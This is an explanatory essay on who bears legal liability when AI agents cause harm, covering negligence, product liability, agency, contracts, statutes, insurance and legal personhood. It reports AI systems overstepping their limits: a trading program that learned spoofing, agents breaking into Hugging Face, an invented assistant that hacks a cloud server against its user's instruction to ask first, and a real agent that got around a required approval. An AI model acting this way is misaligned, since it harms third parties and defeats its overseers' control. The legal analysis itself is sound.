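| Route | What the victim must prove | Usual obstacle when software chose the act |
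|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a foreseeable type of harm | Showing which precaution was missing |
| Defective product | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | Courts may not count software as a product |
| Delegated task | The system was doing, or appeared to be doing, a task the defendant gave it | The system departed from its instructions |
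| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the victim | Most outsiders have no contract with anyone involved |
| Statute | Whatever the statute lists | Many statutes require intent |

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

Negligence is the most general route. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened, notes that its elements are much the same across common-law countries. For a new technology, the standard of care is especially hard to settle. US courts often use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

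B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a runtime check costs a firm $200,000 a year and would prevent a 0.5% yearly chance of a $60 million loss. The expected yearly loss is 0.005 × $60 million = $300,000, which is more than the check costs, so the firm has to install it. If it doesn't and the loss occurs, the victims have a strong claim.

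The answer depends on numbers that the firm seldom knows well. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.3%, the expected loss is $180,000 and the firm may leave the check out. A company with 1,000 identical systems would expect three accidents a year at 0.3% and five at 0.5%, but random variation could easily hide that difference. The burden also includes the value of any useful work the check prevents. If the check blocks honest orders worth $150,000 a year, its total cost rises from $200,000 to $350,000, which is more than the expected loss even at 0.5% ($300,000).

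Few checks remove a risk entirely. If this one removed 80% of the risk, it would save $240,000 a year and the firm would still have to install it. A second check that cost $100,000 and removed the rest would save only $60,000, so leaving it out would not be negligent. If the remaining 0.1% risk led to an injury, the victim could not recover damages for negligence, even though the firm knew about the risk and chose not to pay to remove it.

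Human oversight is a precaution too, and Htin argues that the negligence formula fails when a human cannot do the job. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors miss, a doctor cannot verify its findings, however hard they try. The burden of checking is then practically infinite, so skipping the check is not negligent under the formula. Htin would instead require hospitals to design the doctor's role so that a person can perform it. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Texas already protects developers who comply with that framework. Such a standard gives developers a clear target, but a developer could complete all the required documents and still ship a dangerous system.

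### Which harms count as foreseeable

Courts generally require that a defendant could foresee that some harm may occur and what type it would be, such as financial loss or physical injury, but not the manner in which it happens. IMDA draws this distinction and gives the example of a company that deploys a trading agent. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial losses.

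Under this test, the careful trading firm whose program learned to spoof has a weak argument that the harm was unforeseeable. The traders who lost $3 million would still have to show that the firm took too little care, and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Some members of the Singapore group went further and suggested that because people know agents behave unpredictably, everyone who builds or uses one has foreseen even its unexpected behavior. Others replied that foreseeability means little without a defined type of harm. The second view is closer to existing law, but it may protect fewer defendants each year. Cyprus Mail notes that as agents break into more computer systems, victims will find it easier to argue that the next break-in was foreseeable. Htin's proposed central database of failures would speed this up, because developers could not plead ignorance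 of any failure listed in it.

### Defective products and safer designs

Product liability deals with injuries and property damage from defective goods. Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, gives the example of software that looks for abnormalities in MRI scans but is unreliable on low-resolution images. If the maker does not tell hospitals about this and a patient is misdiagnosed, the patient may have a claim for failure to warn. If the software gets worse at spotting certain abnormalities as it keeps learning, the patient might claim a design defect, arguing that the makers should have designed it to prevent this.

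In many US states, a victim who alleges a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative design. This is a design the maker could have used to reduce the foreseeable risk without adding too much cost or making the product much less useful. According to Mondaq, victims of AI agents may argue that a safer design would have had better guardrails or required human approval for high-stakes actions.

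A known, affordable constraint is good evidence that a product without it was defectively designed. If a rival's surgical robot has a force limit that prevents a certain injury, costs little and rarely interrupts an operation, a maker that left it out has to explain why. The maker's own files can be even more damaging if they show that its engineers built the limit and somebody removed it to save time. Published experiments can also help. In Nandi and colleagues' simulated market, a check stopped every self-match and probably did little to hinder legitimate trading, so a vendor whose trading agent lacks that check would struggle to argue that adding it would have ruined the product. Traders harmed by such an agent would probably have to sue in negligence, because they lost money rather than property, but the same evidence would help them there.

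Makers can argue that a constraint would have made the product worse. Byrd's learning program, for example, earned far less when it could not cancel orders. But most of the lost profit had come from deceiving other traders, and a court should not count that profit as part of the product's usefulness.

Many of these arguments assume that software is a product. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk* says that US courts have historically treated it as a service. This began to change in 2025, when a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The same year, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the point by classifying AI systems as products, according to a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Reason's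 *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the act would make developers spend time and money on precautions instead of on keeping the American lead in AI. Any liability rule diverts resources to precautions, so the objection needs evidence that these particular precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers defects in AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Htin explains that courts must presume a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult for the victim to prove. The company then has to produce evidence to the contrary. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so victims will bring their claims under national law. According to AIhub, the EU has withdrawn a planned second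 directive, on AI liability, which was meant to help victims who have to prove fault. European victims will therefore find it easier to prove a defect than to prove that a hospital or trading firm used a sound product carelessly.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

The largest recent test of these ideas arose from a crash involving a driver-assistance system that a human was supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. According to Electrek, it ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

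McGee settled with the victims, and the case against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025, a jury found that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* puts Tesla's share of the responsibility at 33%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

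After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The Florida jury, however, could hold both a distracted driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same crash, because civil courts can divide fault by percentage. Having a human supervisor therefore gives the company much less protection from liability. Distraction is also one of the most foreseeable ways for a system that depends on an attentive driver to fail, which weakens Tesla's argument that it should not pay for what a distracted driver did.

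The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in the latest reports. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, but the victims dispute this. If Tesla is right, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

The appeal could also affect arguments about alternative designs. In July, business groups filed a brief asking the court to reject what the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) calls a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". They have a point, since a maker cannot copy every safety idea competitors try. But if makers had to include only standard features, an entire industry could avoid liability by leaving a safeguard out. Learned Hand rejected that defence in 1932, in a case about tugboats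 that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs had working radios at the time, but he held that the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them.

### Answering for a delegated task

An employer has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in doing their jobs, even if the employer was careful. The same rule might seem to apply to a firm that delegates work to a program. Mondaq explains three doctrines from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A company is bound by acts it authorised, either by instruction or by habitually allowing them. It is also bound by acts that it led an outsider to reasonably believe it had authorised. Finally, it can become bound by an unauthorised act afterwards, through ratification, if it knowingly accepts the benefits. Ratification might bind the careful trading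 firm if it learned how its program had made $200,000 and kept the money.

The best-known case about delegation to software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. When the airline refused to pay, he took it to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay.

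The tribunal clearly rejected the excuse that the software did it, but its decision is a limited precedent. A small claims decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, as Philosophy News points out, so liability still depended on a lack of care.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that the software Workday sells to employers for screening applicants discriminated. A federal court in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. "Agent" here refers to the company, not its software. The court has not decided whether anyone discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a developer could be directly liable to people it never dealt with because its customers delegated some of their work to it.

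Software probably cannot be an agent in that sense. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The article concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its program acted on its own. That is right, but the company does not always have to pay. If a ladder falls on somebody, its owner normally pays only if the owner was careless or the ladder was defective. By contrast, an employer has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was not careless. If a program cannot do wrong in law, the rule for employers does not cover it unless a court or legislature extends that rule.

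### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

Contracts are a simple way to decide in advance who pays. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed the deal. Such contracts can be hard to undo. In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2*, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused a trading program to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange wanted to undo the trades because of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and held the trades binding. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price was genuine.

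The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, since its programmer at least chose the rule that produced the trade. The programmer of a learning system may know almost nothing about the trades it will make, and IMDA worries that companies could use this ignorance to avoid responsibility. Under the dissenting judge's approach, however, traders could never be quite sure which deals would stand.

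Developers use contracts to limit their liability. Dickinson Wright describes one major AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's AI. These terms do not bind an injured outsider, who never agreed to them and can still sue the provider. But they may let the provider recover any damages it pays from its customer, or prevent the customer from recovering anything from the provider.

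Suppose a patient wins $3 million, and the court finds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. Without a contract between them, the developer pays $2.1 million. If the hospital agreed to cover the developer's losses, it pays all $3 million. The patient is no worse off as long as the hospital can pay.

Future patients may be worse off, because the developer now has less reason to fix the fault. Htin applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the developer could fix the fault once for $200,000, while 100 hospitals would each have to spend $30,000 on extra supervision, the developer should clearly be liable under this principle. A large hospital chain could negotiate a contract that makes the developer liable, but a small clinic or a consumer normally has to accept the standard terms. Singapore's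 Unfair Contract Terms Act and similar laws elsewhere limit some disclaimers. A stricter rule proposed in an SC Media commentary would stop both vendors and the businesses that deploy their systems from disclaiming all responsibility for foreseeable harm.

### Statutes in force and proposed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument but does not give victims a new claim. Cyprus Mail notes that defendants can still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. A developer can presumably also still argue that it was careful, so the law mostly helps victims who already have a good case.

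The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of an intrusion sue if they lost at least $5,000, but like prosecutors, they have difficulty proving intent. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI over the July breach. Others have sued over OpenAI's agents and products. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that suit, and points to its published report on the breach and its decision to hold back a model. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

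On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. It would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage, and would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop them. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, according to a legal review by the law firm Dickinson Wright. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

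Hawley has summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not have to pay. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would therefore be about its safeguards. The rule for operators is less clear. If "recklessly" describes the agent's behaviour, courts would have to find a state of mind in a program, which is the problem the bill was meant to avoid. Hawley's own account, that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly, is easier to apply.

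### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks that existing legal principles can deal with most AI harm if courts trace it back to human decisions. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which divides those decisions into five layers:

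| Layer | Decision at the careful trading firm |
|---|---|
| Objective | To reward the program for profit |
| Training and alignment | To train it against one spoofing detector |
| Deployment | To let it go on learning with real money |
| User's instructions | None, because nobody gave it orders day to day |
| Care after deployment | To have a junior trader watch its alerts |

For developers, deployers and users alike, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. No one would be liable merely for having developed, deployed or used the system. A user who deliberately bypassed a safeguard might be partly responsible, but so might a company that had known the safeguard was weak.

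The layers help an investigator look beyond the person nearest to the accident, but they are less helpful for judging which decisions were careless. Every decision in the table is connected to the spoofing in some way, so a court would still need something like the Hand formula to judge whether the firm should have decided differently.

Hilbert himself identifies four gaps: several companies may have contributed to one harm, victims cannot see inside the system, the system may change after release, and lawsuits take years. He addresses the first by pointing to the US Superfund law on toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for an entire clean-up if nobody can divide the damage. This helps victims, who need to find only one defendant with money, but it could make a company that played a small part in the harm pay for everyone else. He addresses the second by proposing a presumption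 that the company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, which it could rebut with evidence such as records of safety tests. This remedy would not help people harmed by a system when everyone had been careful, because the company could still rebut the presumption.

### Tigers, dogs and strict liability

Strict liability would compensate those people. The DT Next newspaper editorial *Product liability* illustrates it with a tiger that bites a neighbour. The owner has to pay no matter how well he trained and guarded the animal, because he chose to keep a tiger. Bryan Choi, a law professor whom the editorial cites, notes that lawmakers applied the same standard to early aircraft.

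Some members of the Singapore group objected that strict liability treats companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. That is true after any one accident, but careful companies have fewer accidents. In the earlier example, a strictly liable firm would expect to pay $300,000 a year in damages without the first check and $60,000 with it. Since the check costs $200,000, the firm saves $40,000 by installing it. It would still leave out the second check, but it would now have to compensate the victims of the remaining accidents. The objection is stronger for users, who may take less care with an agent if somebody else always pays.

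Htin worries that strict liability could stifle open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with their models. Htin also argues that courts have often begun with strict liability for a new technology and moved towards negligence as people learned to manage it. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think no single regime suits every kind of AI harm. A wrong answer about a discount does seem to need different rules from an attack on a hospital's computers.

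In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose sorting systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, based on how medieval English law treated animals. They compare an owned, low-risk system, such as a city's information chatbot, to a Pomeranian, and its owner puts its mistakes right. An owned, high-risk system, such as a driverless car, is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. A widely copied open-source model is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate. A dangerous agent that nobody owns or controls is like a wolf, and regulators should keep it away from anything important. Weinstock proposes that such agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and what they are allowed to do.

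One difficulty is that a program has no fixed equivalent of a dog's breed. OpenAI's tests showed that the same model can be far more dangerous with some instructions and software than with others, so a tag on the model would not show how dangerous a particular deployment was. The magazine also compares the agents that attacked Hugging Face to wolves, but their owner identified them within days. They were more like dangerous dogs that escaped from a badly built kennel, whose owner is not very hard to identify under the law. Tags would help most with agents released anonymously, although anyone who wants to stay anonymous has a strong reason to remove the tag.

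### Compulsory insurance

Liability encourages care only if the defendant has enough money to lose. A start-up with $10 million can lose at most $10 million, however large the harm. Its expected payment is $50,000 a year without the first check and $10,000 with it. Installing the check would save it $40,000 a year but costs $200,000, so it will probably leave the check out. If the accident happens, the victims will recover only $10 million of the $60 million they lost.

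Compulsory insurance could solve both problems. An insurer that covers the full $60 million would charge at least $300,000 a year without the check and $60,000 with it. The start-up would save $240,000 by installing the check, and the victims would receive full compensation. Htin describes insurers as applying the Hand formula through their prices. Insurers also see accident reports from many companies, including failures that a single company might miss or hide.

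Insurance works well only if insurers can estimate the risk and the accidents are largely independent. If 1,000 firms each face a separate 0.5% chance per year of a $60 million loss, insurers expect about five losses a year, and $300 million in annual premiums covers them. But if all 1,000 firms use the same model and it has the same flaw, they could all suffer the loss in one year, for a total of $60 billion, or 200 years of premiums.

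Keith reports that experts in Washington discussed the Price-Anderson Act as a model for catastrophic AI risks. The Act covers nuclear accidents through compulsory insurance, a shared industry fund and a limit on total liability. A limit makes the risk insurable, but victims or taxpayers usually bear the losses above it. It is also a kind of subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of its worst accidents.

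### Legal personhood for machines

Weinstock suggests giving agents that nobody can trace to an owner a legal status like that of a company. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. If a machine had this status, victims could sue it without first working out which of the many people involved had made the decisive mistake.

A victim who wins a lawsuit against a machine gains little unless the machine has money. A developer could give an agent $1,000 and a risky job, keep the profits, and leave victims to sue the agent. Companies raise the same problem because their owners normally lose only what they invested, but courts can fine or disqualify a company's directors. It is hard to see how courts could penalize a program in a similar way, since its owner can copy it under another name.

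A legislature could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do. Victims would then be compensated, but a law could achieve the same result without making the agent a legal person, by placing that requirement on the developer or deployer. The case for personhood therefore depends mostly on agents that have no owner. For other agents, personhood would let companies argue, as Air Canada unsuccessfully did about its chatbot, that the agent is responsible for its own actions.

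### A booking agent breaks into a server

The Singapore group tested negligence and strict liability on an invented case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that can operate a computer. A customer, Alice, keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document hosted by cloud provider Z, and gives the assistant a link to it. She tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She later asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance at that moment, so the assistant hacks Z's servers to get her details. Z suffers more downtime, and the assistant accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Thieves use the leaked data to impersonate some of those customers. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact and would normally have asked Alice,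 but it thought she was asleep and the class might fill up.

In negligence, each possible defendant has a fairly good answer:

| Defendant | Precautions to expect | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose its weaknesses | It did not know how Y would use the model |
| Maker of the browser tool | Supply a tool that works; perhaps block known harmful sites | The tool did what the assistant told it to do |
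| Company Y | Test the assistant, let users approve its actions, disclose remaining risks | It did these things, and it has no relationship with Z or the other victims |
| Alice | Give sensible instructions | She told the assistant to ask first |
| Cloud provider Z | Keep its servers secure | It met the industry's standards |

The group thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care and the hack had happened anyway. It also saw an argument that the hack was not foreseeable, because breaking into a server was too abnormal a step for an assistant meant for daily errands. That argument was stronger in May 2026, when the group published its paper, than after July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company. In any case, one member had described a real agent that behaved much like Alice's. The agent needed the head of engineering to approve a change to its company's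 software, but he was off work in another time zone, so it found a way around the approval.

The other claims would be against different people. Singapore's product liability law does not cover losses from AI, but where product liability claims are available, the victims could argue that a safer design was possible. Alice's requirement to ask first was only an instruction, which the model could override. Y could have enforced it outside the model, or limited the assistant to the accounts and links that Alice had supplied and made it wait when one was unavailable. Enforcing the requirement outside the model might fail, since hacking through a browser can look much like ordinary typing and clicking. Limiting the assistant's access is more reliable but makes it less useful, so a court would have to decide whether that loss of usefulness was reasonable.

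A claim that Alice is responsible for what she delegated looks weak, because the hack went against her instructions and nobody at Z had reason to think she had approved it. A contract claim is a greater risk, because she is presumably Z's customer and Z's terms may make her liable for any software she connects to its service, whether or not she was careful. Under Y's terms, users remain responsible for what the assistant does, so she might be unable to pass the loss on to Y. Alice could then have to pay for a break-in she had tried to prevent, even though she had the least control over the assistant. AB 316 would not help her, since it removes a defence without giving her a claim against Y.

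Under strict liability, a legislature could make one company pay the victims first and then recover shares from the others. Y is the most sensible choice because it decided to sell an assistant that could do almost anything in a browser, it can add the cost of accidents to its price, and it can bargain with the model's developer over who bears that cost. Z and its other customers had no chance to bargain. Y's best objection is that it can't predict how far the damage from one errand might spread. The group considered limiting liability to a fixed sum or to victims within one or two steps of the agent. A one-step limit would presumably compensate Z but not the people whose data leaked, although they had even less to do with Alice's class than Z did. A fixed sum backed by compulsory insurance would at least pay something to both.
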